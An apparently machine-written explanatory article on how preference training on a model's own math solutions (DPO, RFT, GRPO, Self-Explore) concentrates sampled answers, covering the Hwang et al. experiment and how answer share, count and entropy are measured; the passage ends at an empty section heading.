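# Answer concentration and overconfidence in preference learning on a model's own solutions

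## How a model is trained on its own right and wrong solutions

Preference learning on a model's own solutions is a method of training a language model on problems whose answers a program can check, such as school and competition mathematics. The model writes many solutions to each training question, a program sorts them into right and wrong by comparing their final answers with an answer key, and further training makes the right solutions more probable relative to the wrong ones. This usually raises accuracy, but researchers have noticed that the trained model also tends to give fewer different answers when it is sampled repeatedly on a new question. The samples gather on one answer, which may or may not be correct. This shift, known as answer concentration, can come from better reasoning or from overconfidence, in which a model gives an answer in a larger share of its samples than its accuracy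 justifies.

### Sampling and the answer distribution

A language model writes a solution one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the network computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The model draws the next token at random from these probabilities and repeats the process until the solution ends. At temperature $T=1$ it uses its original probabilities, and lower temperatures favour the tokens that already score highest. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20 at temperature 1, they have about 0.88 and 0.12 at temperature 0.7. As $T$ approaches zero, the probability of choosing the top token approaches 1. In this limit, called greedy decoding, the model produces a single fixed solution per question.

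At any temperature above zero, two runs on the same question can choose different tokens early on and finish with different answers. A model's answer distribution for a question is the set of probabilities with which it gives each final answer. The probability of an answer is the total probability of all the solutions that end in it. There are too many solutions to list, so researchers estimate the distribution by sampling many times and counting the answers. The estimate depends on the temperature, so a comparison between two models is only fair when both use the same one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.7 to 1.0 as the typical range for generating varied solutions.

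### From samples to preference pairs

One question shows the procedure. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, reproduce an item from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems: a babysitter earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes, so how much does she earn? The answer key has 10. Suppose that a model writes ten solutions. Four end in 10. Three end in 600, having multiplied 12 by 50 as though the wage were per minute. Two end in 6, having read 50 minutes as 0.5 hours, and one ends in 14.4, having turned the fraction upside down. (These counts are invented for illustration.)

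A short program compares the final answer in each solution with the key and labels the whole solution "correct" or "incorrect". This outcome label gives no information about the individual steps. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Self-Explore* that the label is more trustworthy for some questions than for others. Faulty reasoning seldom leads to the right answer when the answer can be any number, but it often does on true-or-false or multiple-choice questions. The label also marks an entire solution as incorrect when its only mistake is near the end.

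A preference pair consists of two solutions to the same question, here a correct one marked chosen and an incorrect one marked rejected. The ten babysitting solutions could supply four pairs if each solution appears only once. Hwang and colleagues sampled 100 solutions per training question at temperature 0.7. They removed near-duplicates, then matched each correct solution with the incorrect one that differed from it most in wording, as measured by edit distance. They kept at most eight pairs per question so that questions with a near-even split of right and wrong solutions would not supply a disproportionate number of pairs. Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, sampled eight solutions per question and picked one correct and one incorrect solution at random.

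Under either recipe, a question contributes nothing if the model always gets it right or always gets it wrong. For DeepSeek-Math, one of the three models that Hwang and colleagues trained, about 99% of the GSM8K training questions had at least one usable correct solution, but only about 90% yielded a pair, mostly because the others lacked a wrong solution. On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, about 82% of questions yielded a pair, and correct solutions were in short supply. The training data therefore lean towards questions on which the model's answers already vary.

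### SFT, RFT and DPO

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual first stage. It trains the model to reproduce given solutions, typically human-written ones, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_i \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where $x_i$ is a question, $y_i$ its solution, and $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$ the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ assigns to the whole solution, i.e. the product of its token probabilities. The loss falls as the given solutions become more probable.

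Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) uses the same loss as supervised fine-tuning (SFT) but different data. The SFT model samples solutions to the training questions, a program discards those with wrong answers, and a new round of supervised training uses only the rest. Yuan and colleagues added such solutions to the original human-written ones and raised the GSM8K accuracy of LLaMA-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, from 35.9% to 41.7%. The 33-billion-parameter version did not improve, scoring 54.6% before and 54.5% after.

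Direct preference optimization (DPO) does use them. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, designed it for pairs of responses that human judges had ranked. In mathematics the answer key takes the judges' place, and the loss is unchanged:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\rho(y_w)}{\rho(y_l)}\right)\right], \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

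The symbols have the following meanings:

- $x$ is the question, $y_w$ the chosen solution and $y_l$ the rejected one (the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose").
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all preference pairs in the training set.
- $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the starting checkpoint, which is the model as it was just before this stage.
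- $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.
- $\beta$ is a positive constant that sets how strongly the method ties the model to the reference.

The ratio $\rho(y)$ measures how far training has moved the probability of a solution $y$ from its initial value. At the start of training, the model and the reference are identical, so $\rho$ equals 1 for both solutions, the expression inside $\sigma$ is zero, and the loss for every pair is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Gradient descent then raises the probability of the chosen solution relative to the rejected one.

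Rafailov and colleagues derived the loss from a standard reinforcement learning objective, which maximises a reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution has moved from the reference. A small $\beta$ penalises this movement only lightly. Suppose training must lower the loss on one pair from 0.69 to 0.41. The ratio of the chosen solution's probability to the rejected one's must then grow to 4 times its value under the reference if $\beta = 0.5$, and to 1,024 times if $\beta = 0.1$. Even the larger factor requires only a relative change of about 7% per token across 100 tokens, because a solution's probability is a product over all its tokens.

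Hwang and colleagues trained a base model with SFT, sampled from it, ran one epoch of RFT (a single pass through the data) to get the starting checkpoint, and then applied DPO with that checkpoint as the reference. Some groups repeat the sampling and training. In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2025) drew 50 new samples per question from each updated model and built the next training set from those.

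*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a related reinforcement-learning method. GRPO samples a group of solutions to each question and scores each one by subtracting the group's mean reward from its reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the four correct babysitting solutions would score about +1.22 and the six incorrect ones about −0.82. Training then raises the probability of the correct solutions and lowers that of the incorrect ones. GRPO draws fresh samples as the model changes, whereas a single round of DPO uses a fixed set of pairs.

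### Scoring a model that gives many answers

Three measures recur in this literature. The first, pass@1, is the chance that one sample is correct, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ samples is. The standard estimate of pass@k comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). It takes $n$ samples, of which $c$ are correct, and computes

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

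The fraction is the probability that $k$ solutions picked from the $n$ without replacement are all wrong. The third measure, maj@k, checks whether the most frequent answer among $k$ samples is right. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) proposed choosing the answer this way to get better answers from an existing model.

For the babysitting question, $n=10$ and $c=4$. Pass@1 is 0.40, pass@5 is $1 - 6/252$, or about 0.98, and the majority vote over all ten samples is correct, because 10 appears four times and the next most common answer, 600, appears three times. If three samples on a second question are right, five share one wrong answer and two give other wrong answers, pass@1 drops only to 0.30 and pass@5 to about 0.92, but the majority vote is wrong. A benchmark score averages such results over all the benchmark's questions.

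*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* notes that the correct answer can win a vote even if only 30% of the model's samples reach it, as long as the errors scatter over many values. If the errors agree with one another, more samples only make the wrong result more certain. Published pass@1 figures can differ from the average over random samples, because many papers, including Wu and colleagues', compute pass@1 from a single greedy solution per question.

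### Why train this way

Models are trained on their own solutions partly to reduce cost. Detailed human-written solutions are slow and expensive to produce. Solutions from a stronger commercial model also cost money, and Hwang and colleagues argue that the stronger model's ability limits what the student model can learn. Sampling from the model itself requires only questions, an answer key and computing time.

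A second reason is that models often reach the right answer in some samples without reaching it in most. Tu and colleagues tested the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, a 500-problem benchmark. Greedy decoding solved 64.2% of the problems, a majority vote over eight samples solved 74.6%, and at least one of eight samples was right on 87.8% (pass@8). One round of DPO on pairs built from outcome labels alone raised the greedy score to 74.2% and the majority vote to 78.2%, while pass@8 barely changed, at 87.6%. But in the same experiment, the greedy score of LLaMA3.1-8B, a weaker model at mathematics, fell from 21.6% to 20.0%.

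DPO also needs much less computing power than reinforcement learning. Tu and colleagues ran six epochs of DPO on a version of Qwen2.5 specialised in mathematics. The resulting model averaged 48.2% on five benchmarks, against 48.8% and 47.7% for two reinforcement-learning systems built on the same base model. The DPO training fitted on a single 80-gigabyte GPU, while the system that scored 48.8% needed 32 GPUs for a day and a half.

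### Different answers and different reasoning

Samples can vary in their answers or in their reasoning, and one can vary much more than the other. Yuan and colleagues list five correct solutions to the babysitting question, all with the answer 10. Some find the pay per minute and multiply by 50, another finds the fraction of an hour worked, and others do the whole calculation in one expression. Conversely, ten solutions may set up a problem identically but make arithmetic errors at different points and reach ten different answers.

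The same authors counted distinct reasoning by comparing the equations in each correct solution. Their fine-tuned LLaMA-7B produced on average 53.3 correct solutions per 100 samples on the training questions, but only 5.25 distinct lists of equations. The 33-billion-parameter model produced 88.7 correct solutions but only 2.78 distinct lists. The authors attribute this to overfitting on the training questions and give it as the main reason RFT did not help the larger model. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 increased that model's distinct lists to 4.77 and reduced its correct solutions to 82.4 per 100. Even these low counts overstate the variety, because 3+4=7 and 4+3=7 are counted as different.

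Wu and colleagues measured the diversity of correct and incorrect solutions separately, by wording, by meaning and, for mathematics, by the equations used. Diversity fell in both groups over successive rounds of training, both with repeated SFT on the model's own correct solutions and with DPO. Correct solutions to a numerical question all have the same answer, so the decline among them must come from less varied reasoning or wording. The decline among incorrect solutions is harder to interpret, because it could also mean that the model had begun to converge on a single wrong answer.

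## The experiment that found fewer answers after preference training

Hwang and colleagues at KAIST, a South Korean university, counted the distinct final answers in a mathematics model's samples and found fewer after preference training than before it. This count shows directly whether the answers have begun to converge on one value. Their main aim was to make DPO more accurate by locating the first mistake in each wrong solution. They reported the answer counts in an appendix, partly to explain why their most accurate model gained so little from majority voting.

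### Three models and two sets of problems

Hwang and colleagues trained three open models with seven billion parameters each: Mistral-7B, a general-purpose model, and Llemma-7B and DeepSeek-Math-7B, which had already had extra training on mathematical text. They used GSM8K, with 7,473 training and 1,319 test questions, and MATH, with 7,500 and 5,000. For each model and dataset, they compared their new method, Self-Explore, with SFT, RFT and DPO. The RFT runs started from the base model, not the SFT model. DPO started from a one-epoch RFT checkpoint and ran for up to three epochs on pairs of whole solutions, with $\beta = 0.1$ in their released code. Self-Explore applied DPO to the same checkpoint, but the rejected text in each pair was a single wrong step.

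The rejected solutions in the DPO pairs lack their last line, which states the answer (e.g. "The answer is 600"). When the authors left this line in, accuracy dropped significantly. The trained model often wrote conclusions that did not follow from its own reasoning and gave seemingly random answers. The authors think the near-identical last lines of the chosen and rejected solutions caused this. With the line removed, DPO still lowers the probability of the faulty calculation, but it does not directly lower the probability of the sentence that states the wrong answer.

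### Finding the first wrong step

Ordinary DPO lowers the relative probability of a rejected solution as a whole, including any correct steps. Suppose a wrong solution to the babysitting question has three lines: the pay is $12 an hour; 50 minutes is 0.5 hours; 12 × 0.5 = 6. Only the second line is wrong, since the third multiplies correctly but uses the wrong number of hours. Hwang and colleagues call the second line the "first pit" and argue that training should discourage only that line.

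To find the pit, they give the RFT model the question and the first line of the wrong solution, and have the model finish the solution four times at temperature 0.7. They repeat this from the end of each later line. The pit is the first line from which none of the four attempts reaches the right answer. If every line leads to at least one success, they discard the solution.

They then build a new pair. The prompt is the question plus the lines before the pit. The rejected text is the pit alone, and the chosen text is a complete, correct continuation from the line just before the pit. If the pit is the first line, they use the original chosen solution as the chosen text.

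This procedure tests whether the model can still reach the answer from a line, not whether the line is wrong. If the model succeeds from a correct line with probability $p$, all four attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^4$, which is 24% for $p = 0.3$ and 66% for $p = 0.1$. With 32 attempts, the second figure falls to about 3%. Raising the number of attempts for Mistral-7B on MATH from 4 to 32 moved the average position of the pit later, from step 1.86 to step 3.13. But test accuracy did not improve, going from 17.48% to 17.10% on MATH and from 70.96% to 70.05% on GSM8K.

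The Self-Explore paper suggests that a correct step may still be worth avoiding if the model usually goes wrong after it. If this is right, Self-Explore also teaches a model to avoid valid approaches that it usually fails to carry out. That could narrow its range of solutions further, though the paper does not test this.

Better labels raised accuracy slightly. On a reduced set of 5,800 GSM8K pairs, Mistral-7B reached 66.64% with ordinary DPO, 68.46% when its own RFT version identified the wrong steps, and 69.14% when GPT-4 identified them and wrote the correct continuations.

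### Accuracy

Self-Explore beat SFT on both datasets with all three models. The gains on GSM8K were 13.19 percentage points for Mistral, 10.23 for Llemma and 11.30 for DeepSeek-Math. On MATH they were 1.98, 3.16 and 3.54 points. All these scores come from greedy decoding.

With DeepSeek-Math the authors also varied how much text went into each side of a pair:

| Chosen text | Rejected text | GSM8K (%) | MATH (%) |
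|---|---|---|---|
| Whole solution | Whole solution (ordinary DPO) | 74.83 | 34.92 |
| Whole continuation | First wrong step (Self-Explore) | 78.47 | 37.68 |
| First correct step | First wrong step | 75.74 | 35.76 |
| Whole continuation | First wrong step and everything after it | 75.89 | 36.82 |

Step-level pairs also beat whole-solution pairs when the authors replaced DPO with IPO, a related preference loss.

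The MATH column matters most here because the authors studied the answer distribution mainly on that dataset. The one-epoch RFT checkpoint scored 34.82%. Ordinary DPO raised that to 34.92%, or five more problems out of 5,000, while Self-Explore raised it to 37.68%, or 143 more. For Llemma and DeepSeek-Math, the best of five epochs of RFT scored higher on MATH than DPO. The authors tried several learning rates and reported the best result for each method. They mention no separate validation set, so they probably chose by test accuracy, which would inflate every method's score somewhat.

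GPT-4 also graded solutions to 100 GSM8K test questions on a scale of 1 to 5. Its average scores for logical robustness were 3.87 for the RFT model, 4.19 for DPO and 4.27 for Self-Explore. This is weak evidence of better reasoning, because the grading prompt included the reference solution and the scores may largely reflect whether the final answer was right.

### One hundred samples per test problem

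To analyze the answers, the authors sampled 100 solutions to each MATH test problem from each version of DeepSeek-Math at temperature 0.7, or half a million solutions per version. They sorted the solutions to each problem by likelihood, the probability the model gives to the whole text, and calculated every measure over the top $k$. Their maj@k and pass@k therefore describe the $k$ most likely solutions, whereas other studies use $k$ random ones, and the two definitions coincide only at $k = 100$.

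SFT gave the most distinct answers, followed by RFT, DPO and Self-Explore. DPO and Self-Explore had the highest dominant-answer share. The authors plotted both measures as curves but stated only the order in the text, without values or error margins, so the size of the effect is hard to judge. Part of the decline came before any preference training, since RFT uses no rejected solutions and already gave fewer distinct answers than SFT.

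They also measured how much the solutions differed as texts. BERT, an older language model, converted each solution into a vector, and the authors averaged the distance between all pairs of vectors for a problem:

$$\bar{\delta} = \binom{N}{2}^{-1} \sum_{m<n} \delta(v_m, v_n)$$

Here $v_m$ is the vector for the $m$-th solution to the problem, $\delta$ is the distance between two vectors, and $N = 100$, which makes 4,950 pairs per problem. The distances generally followed the same order as the answer counts, with DPO and Self-Explore below SFT and RFT. Smaller distances are evidence of less varied writing but only weak evidence about the answers, because two solutions that differ in one digit can have almost the same vector and still end in different numbers.

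Accuracy depended on how many of the samples the authors included:

| Training | Most likely solution correct (%) | All 100 solutions correct, on average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RFT | 37.6 | 33.6 |
| DPO | 36.7 | 33.7 |
| Self-Explore | 38.8 | 36.7 |

Self-Explore lost the least accuracy when less likely solutions were included, 2.1 points compared with 3.0 for DPO and 4.0 for RFT. The paper presents this as a benefit of preference training, because even solutions the model rarely writes tend to be about as good as its most likely one.

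Under majority voting, RFT overtook Self-Explore at $k = 6$ and SFT overtook it at $k = 15$, although Self-Explore's individual solutions were right more often than RFT's. When most samples already agree, further votes seldom change the result. SFT and RFT also did better than the two preference-trained models on pass@k. The paper attributes this to wider exploration.

GSM8K showed a similar pattern. SFT and RFT started behind at small $k$, roughly caught up on maj@k, and reached or passed the other two on pass@k. Unexpectedly, the DPO model's accuracy rose as less likely solutions were included, so its most probable solutions were right less often than the rest. The paper calls this a possible misalignment and uses it to argue for step-level training. Length could be part of the cause, because a solution's likelihood is the product of its token probabilities, which favours short texts. The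 paper's one example of a DPO failure is a solution that stops too early.

### Equal accuracy, fewer answers

The most informative comparison is between DPO and RFT on MATH. Over all 100 samples, the two models were almost equally accurate (33.7% and 33.6%), but DPO's samples were more concentrated on one answer.

Simple arithmetic shows where the extra agreement must have gone. Let $a$ be the average share of correct samples and $D$ the average dominant-answer share. On a problem where the dominant answer is right, its share and the share of correct samples are the same number. Only the problems where it is wrong can make $D$ and $a$ differ:

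$$D - a = \frac{1}{Q} \sum_{q \in W} (s_q - c_q)$$

Here $Q$ is the number of problems, $W$ is the set of problems whose dominant answer is wrong, $s_q$ is the share of that wrong answer, and $c_q$ is the share of the right one. If $D$ rises while $a$ stays the same, the sum on the right must grow by the full increase in $D$, so wrong answers must lead on more problems or by larger margins.

Two invented problems show how the average dominant share can rise while average accuracy stays the same. Under RFT, the most common answer to problem A is right and has 50% of the samples. On problem B, the right answer has 17% and the most common answer, which is wrong, has 25%. Average accuracy is 33.5% and the average dominant share is 37.5%. After DPO, the right answer to A has 60%, the right answer to B has 7%, and the wrong answer to B has 55%. Average accuracy is still 33.5%, but the average dominant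 share is now 57.5%. The model has improved on A and got worse on B, and 15 of the 20 points of increase in the average dominant share come from the wrong answer to B.

A general improvement in reasoning therefore cannot explain DPO's extra concentration on MATH, because it would also have raised $a$. The comparison is less clear for Self-Explore. Its accuracy over all samples was 3.1 points higher than RFT's, so some of its agreement comes from additional right answers, and how much is left after accounting for them cannot be calculated without values for $D$.

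The authors do not state which RFT checkpoint they sampled. Its most likely solution was right more often than DPO's, whereas the one-epoch checkpoint from which DPO started had a slightly lower greedy score than DPO. They may therefore have used the best of five epochs, in which case the experiment compares two finished methods rather than one model before and after DPO. The authors also did not measure how often a dominant answer with a given share of the samples is right, so more agreement at equal accuracy does not prove overconfidence.

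### The case for overfitting

Hwang and colleagues hypothesise that the models learned too much from too few questions. They suggest that training on a confined set of solutions produced sharp peaks in the distribution that "may accurately represent the training data but fail to generalize" to new questions. They warned of "exploitation (or overfitting)" in the April 2024 preprint, and changed this to "overconfidence" in the version published that November. In the later version they also suspect over-optimisation, which *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) describes as training loss falling without outputs improving.

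The paper's main evidence for overfitting is the reward accuracy during training, which is the fraction of preference pairs where $\rho$, the factor by which a solution's probability has changed since the start of training, is higher for the chosen text than for the rejected text. For DeepSeek-Math, reward accuracy quickly approached 1 on both datasets, with DPO and with Self-Explore.

The authors offer two explanations. The first is that the RFT model wrote the chosen texts and the SFT model wrote the rejected ones, so the two differ in origin as well as correctness. This fits Self-Explore, where the continuations come from the RFT model. But according to the authors' description of the method, the SFT model wrote both the chosen and rejected texts in the ordinary DPO pairs, and reward accuracy reached 1 there too. The second explanation is that the model could quickly learn a limited number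 of questions. This is plausible because the 39,769 MATH pairs for DeepSeek-Math came from about 6,170 questions, so each question appeared about 19 times over three epochs.

DPO aims for high reward accuracy on training pairs, and a pair counts as correct however small the margin. The paper treats its high accuracy as suspicious because, it says, the original DPO work showed win rates of about 60–70%. But Rafailov and colleagues used "win rate" for how often GPT-4 preferred one method's output to another's, and they checked those judgements against human ones. Reward accuracy is a different measurement, so the gap between the two numbers is not a reason for suspicion.

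Hwang and colleagues did not measure reward accuracy on pairs from questions outside the training set, which would have been a useful comparison. The "test" pairs in their code are the first 100 training pairs, and a comment describes them as dummy data. Accuracy on unseen pairs could have risen or fallen during training, since work on other kinds of preference data has found both gains and losses outside the training pairs. The chat model in *Zephyr* (2023) reached perfect accuracy on its training pairs after one epoch of DPO but still scored best on chat benchmarks after three. In *LatentCP-DPO* (2026), a small model's accuracy on unseen pairs fell from 57.07% to 54.13% while its training loss kept falling.

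The test scores within the study do not track reward accuracy either. DPO on MATH looks most like overfitting, because it fitted the training pairs almost perfectly but gained only 0.1 points on new problems. On GSM8K, DPO fitted its pairs just as well but scored 74.83%, against 71.42% for RFT. Self-Explore fitted its pairs equally well and gained 2.86 points on MATH, while producing the fewest distinct answers. Its training therefore improved accuracy per solution on new problems. It lost the benefit of drawing many samples, but a model can lose that without overfitting.

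Settling the matter would require the same answer counts for the training questions. The paper's explanation would have direct support if the dominant answers there were nearly always right, while equally dominant answers to test questions were often wrong. The analysis covered only test problems and only one of the paper's three models.

They also believe that training on a model's own solutions makes the loss of diversity worse, but they did not compare its effect on diversity with that of training on another model's solutions. They did train Mistral-7B on continuations written by DeepSeek-Math and by GPT-4, but they reported only the accuracy of the resulting models. Training on a model's own solutions may not always reduce diversity, since *MARGE*, a later method that also does this, improved both single-sample accuracy and diversity.

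## How the dominant answer's share and the number of distinct answers are measured

Hwang and colleagues counted answers among 100 samples per problem at a temperature of 0.7. The same models would have produced different counts with 20 samples or at a temperature of 1.0, so a fair comparison needs matching sample counts and temperatures. Even then, a model that becomes more accurate will usually give fewer distinct answers, because it has fewer wrong samples that can differ from one another.

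### From solutions to counts

The first step is to fix the number of samples per question and the decoding settings, meaning the temperature and any rule that excludes unlikely tokens. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) drew 16 samples per prompt at temperature 0.6 from every model they compared, although the recommended temperature for the base model was 1.0.

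A program then extracts the final answer from each solution and converts it to a standard form, so that 1/2 and 0.5 count as one answer. The program used in *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (Rath, Dandekar and colleagues, 2026) removes formatting commands, currency signs, thousands separators and phrases such as "the answer is". It compares two numbers as exact fractions and anything else as text, so $x+1$ and $1+x$ would count as different answers. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) used a checker that treats mathematically equivalent answers as the same. If a program misses an equivalence, it counts one answer as two, which raises the number of distinct answers and can lower the dominant answer's share. Missed equivalences can also make training seem to reduce the number of distinct answers when the model has only learned to write all its fractions the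 same way.

Some solutions contain no final answer, for instance because the model reached its length limit. Rath and colleagues treat these as one extra category, as do Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) in *The Invisible Leash*. Zhao (2026) discards them in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, and *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) leaves them out of its set of distinct answers. Suppose that 12 of 20 samples end in 7, four end in 9 and four have no answer. With the extra category, the dominant answer's share is 0.60 and the number of distinct answers is three. Without it, the share is 0.75 and the number is two.

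Rath and colleagues keep missing answers as a separate category, because discarding them can make a model look more concentrated when its output has only started to break down. This category adds one to the number of distinct answers on every question where an answer is missing. An extractor that takes the last number in an unfinished solution as the answer can inflate the count much more, because each unfinished solution may add a different false answer. The safest approach is to report the rate of missing answers separately for each model.

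Researchers calculate each measure for each question and then average the results. The average can hide large differences between questions. A mean dominant-answer share of 0.60 could come from a share of 0.60 on every question, or from 1.00 on half of them and 0.20 on the other half.

### Share, count and entropy

Let $N$ be the number of samples for a question and $n_j$ the number of them that give answer $j$. The dominant-answer share $s$, the unique-answer count $u$ and the answer entropy $H$ are

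$$s = \max_j \frac{n_j}{N}, \qquad u = \#\{j : n_j > 0\}, \qquad H = -\sum_j \frac{n_j}{N}\ln\frac{n_j}{N}$$

The sum runs over the answers that appear at least once. Entropy measures how evenly the samples spread over the answers. It is 0 when all samples agree and $\ln N$ when they all differ. The logarithm here is natural, so entropy is measured in nats. $e^H$ is the number of equally common answers that would have the same entropy, which is easier to picture.

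An invented question with 20 samples shows how the measures behave:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Samples per answer | 8, 5, 3, 2, 1, 1 | 16, 3, 1 |
| Dominant-answer share | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Unique-answer count | 6 | 3 |
| Answer entropy (nats) | 1.53 | 0.61 |
| Equally common answers with the same entropy | 4.6 | 1.8 |

The entropy after training, for example, is $0.80 \times 0.22 + 0.15 \times 1.90 + 0.05 \times 3.00$, or about 0.61.

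None of the formulas uses the answer key, so every figure in the table is the same whichever answer is right. The trained model is correct in 80% of its samples if the answer with 16 samples is right, in 15% if the answer with three samples is right, and in none if no sample gave the right answer. The formulas also don't depend on which answer is dominant, so the answer with 16 samples could be one that only a single sample gave before training.

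Each measure loses some information about the distribution. The share measures only the top answer, so it is the same for counts of 16 and 4 as for counts of 16, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The unique-answer count doesn't measure how common each answer is, so it is three for counts of 16, 3 and 1 and also for counts of 7, 7 and 6. Entropy depends on the whole distribution, but a fall in entropy can mean either that the top answer gained samples or that rare answers disappeared.

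Share and entropy can indicate opposite changes in concentration. If the counts go from 10 and 10 to 11, 3, 3 and 3, the share rises from 0.50 to 0.55, which suggests more concentration, while entropy rises from 0.69 to 1.18, which suggests less. This seems to be rare in practice. Zhao sampled five completions from each step of 300 solutions and checked whether the answers became steadily more concentrated from one step to the next. Entropy and share gave the same result for 298 solutions. In the other two, both measures rose at once.

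Another measure is the probability that two samples disagree. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, calculate it for correct samples only, as $1 - \sum_j q_j^2$, where $q_j$ is the fraction of correct samples that give solution $j$. They designed it for tasks with many valid solutions, such as colouring a graph. If a question has one right answer, all correct samples agree and the measure is zero for every model. The same calculation is still useful when applied to all answers or only to the wrong ones. In the 20-sample example, two different samples picked at random disagree 78% of the time before training and 35% after.

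### Sample size, temperature and question format

More samples turn up more of a model's rare answers. If $p_j$ is the true probability of answer $j$, the expected count is

$$\mathbb{E}[u] = \sum_j \left[1 - (1-p_j)^N\right]$$

Suppose the model has six possible answers, with true probabilities equal to the fractions in the "before" column. On average, 5 samples contain 3.1 distinct answers, 20 samples contain 5.1, and 100 samples contain nearly all six. Real models have many more rare answers. When Song and colleagues sampled repeatedly from two base models on mathematics questions, the number of distinct answers kept growing but stayed below 50 per question on average.

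Small samples also distort the other two measures. They overestimate the dominant answer's share, because the measured share is that of whichever answer happens to lead in the sample. If a model gives two answers with equal probability, the true share is 0.50, but the measured share averages 0.69 with 5 samples and 0.54 with 100. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on general question answering and found that the usual formula underestimates entropy at typical sample sizes such as 10.

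Statisticians have approximate corrections for both problems. For the number of distinct answers, McCabe and colleagues adapt a correction that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. It multiplies the count by $N/(N-f)$, where $f$ is the number of answers that occur only once. This raises the example's counts from 6 to 6.7 and from 3 to 3.2. The formula is undefined when every sample has a different answer, because it then divides by zero. For entropy, Zhao checked the results with the Miller–Madow correction, which adds $(u-1)/(2N)$. In the example it adds 0.125 nats before training and 0.05 after, so the fall in entropy grows from 0.91 to 0.99. The uncorrected figures slightly understate the change because the error is larger for the more varied distribution.

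A simpler remedy is to compare equal numbers of samples. If one study drew 100 samples and another drew 20, the first can report how many answers a random subset of $k = 20$ would contain on average:

$$u_k = \sum_j \left[1 - \binom{N-n_j}{k}\bigg/\binom{N}{k}\right]$$

This is the pass@k formula applied to each answer. *EliteReplay* (2026) uses the same idea to count distinct strategies among the correct solutions in a random subset. The disagreement probability needs less adjustment because it depends mainly on the common answers. When d'Aliberti and colleagues quadrupled the number of samples to 32 per problem, their version of this probability changed by at most 0.010.

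Sampling temperature affects all of these measures. d'Aliberti and colleagues found that raising it can produce more distinct solutions but sometimes lowers accuracy. Rath and colleagues sampled at 1.0 and excluded no tokens, whereas Hwang and colleagues sampled at 0.7, so counts from the two studies are not directly comparable. Even when a study samples all its models at the same temperature, the differences between them may be larger or smaller at another temperature.

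The entropy of the token probabilities is easy to record while a model writes, but it cannot replace answer entropy. Wu, Xuan and colleagues measured both with 32 samples per question on mathematics benchmarks. After training with a variant of GRPO, the 1.5-billion-parameter model ProRL was less certain about individual tokens but more consistent in its final answers. Average token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52, while answer entropy fell from 1.30 to 0.66.

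A question's format limits the values these measures can take. With four options, the number of distinct answers cannot exceed four (five if missing answers have a category), the dominant answer's share cannot fall below 0.25 unless some answers are missing, and the entropy of the four options cannot exceed 1.39 nats. Averages over a benchmark that mixes multiple-choice and open numerical questions therefore depend on the proportion of each, and comparisons between benchmarks mean little.

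### How accuracy alone lowers the count

When a question has one right answer, every distinct answer beyond that one comes from a wrong sample. A model that makes fewer mistakes therefore has fewer chances to show different answers, even if its mistakes are as varied as ever. For a single question, the entropy formula separates into a part that depends only on accuracy and a part that depends on the wrong answers:

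$$H = -c\ln c - (1-c)\ln(1-c) + (1-c)\,H_{\text{wrong}}$$

Here $c$ is the fraction of samples that are correct and $H_{\text{wrong}}$ is the entropy among the wrong samples. Suppose the dominant answer in the 20-sample example is correct both before and after training. Then $c$ rises from 0.40 to 0.80, and $H_{\text{wrong}}$ falls from 1.42 to 0.56. If $H_{\text{wrong}}$ had stayed at 1.42, total entropy would still have dropped from 1.53 to 0.79, so higher accuracy explains 0.74 of the 0.91-nat drop. The remaining 0.17 may not mean that the errors became narrower, because only four samples are wrong after training, too few to include all five distinct wrong answers seen before.

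ProRL's lower answer entropy came with a rise in accuracy from 54.5% to 65.4%, so some of the fall probably comes from extra correct samples. One way to remove this effect is to look only at questions the model never gets right. Song and colleagues took training questions for which no sample had yet been correct and compared the samples drawn during GRPO training with an equal number from the untrained model. GRPO still produced fewer distinct answers, although the unsolved questions may not have been the same for both. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025), using 256 responses per question, similarly reports that answer entropy fell after reinforcement learning at every level of difficulty, including on questions that the base model almost never solved.

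The same problem affects measures of how much solutions differ as texts. Karouzos and colleagues compared the average distance between all 16 outputs with the average distance between only the correct ones, across several stages of training. On mathematics, 57–64% of the loss of variety remained among the correct outputs, and they attribute the rest to the removal of wrong ones. They measured variety in writing and reasoning, not in final answers.

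### GRPO and RFT with the effect of accuracy removed

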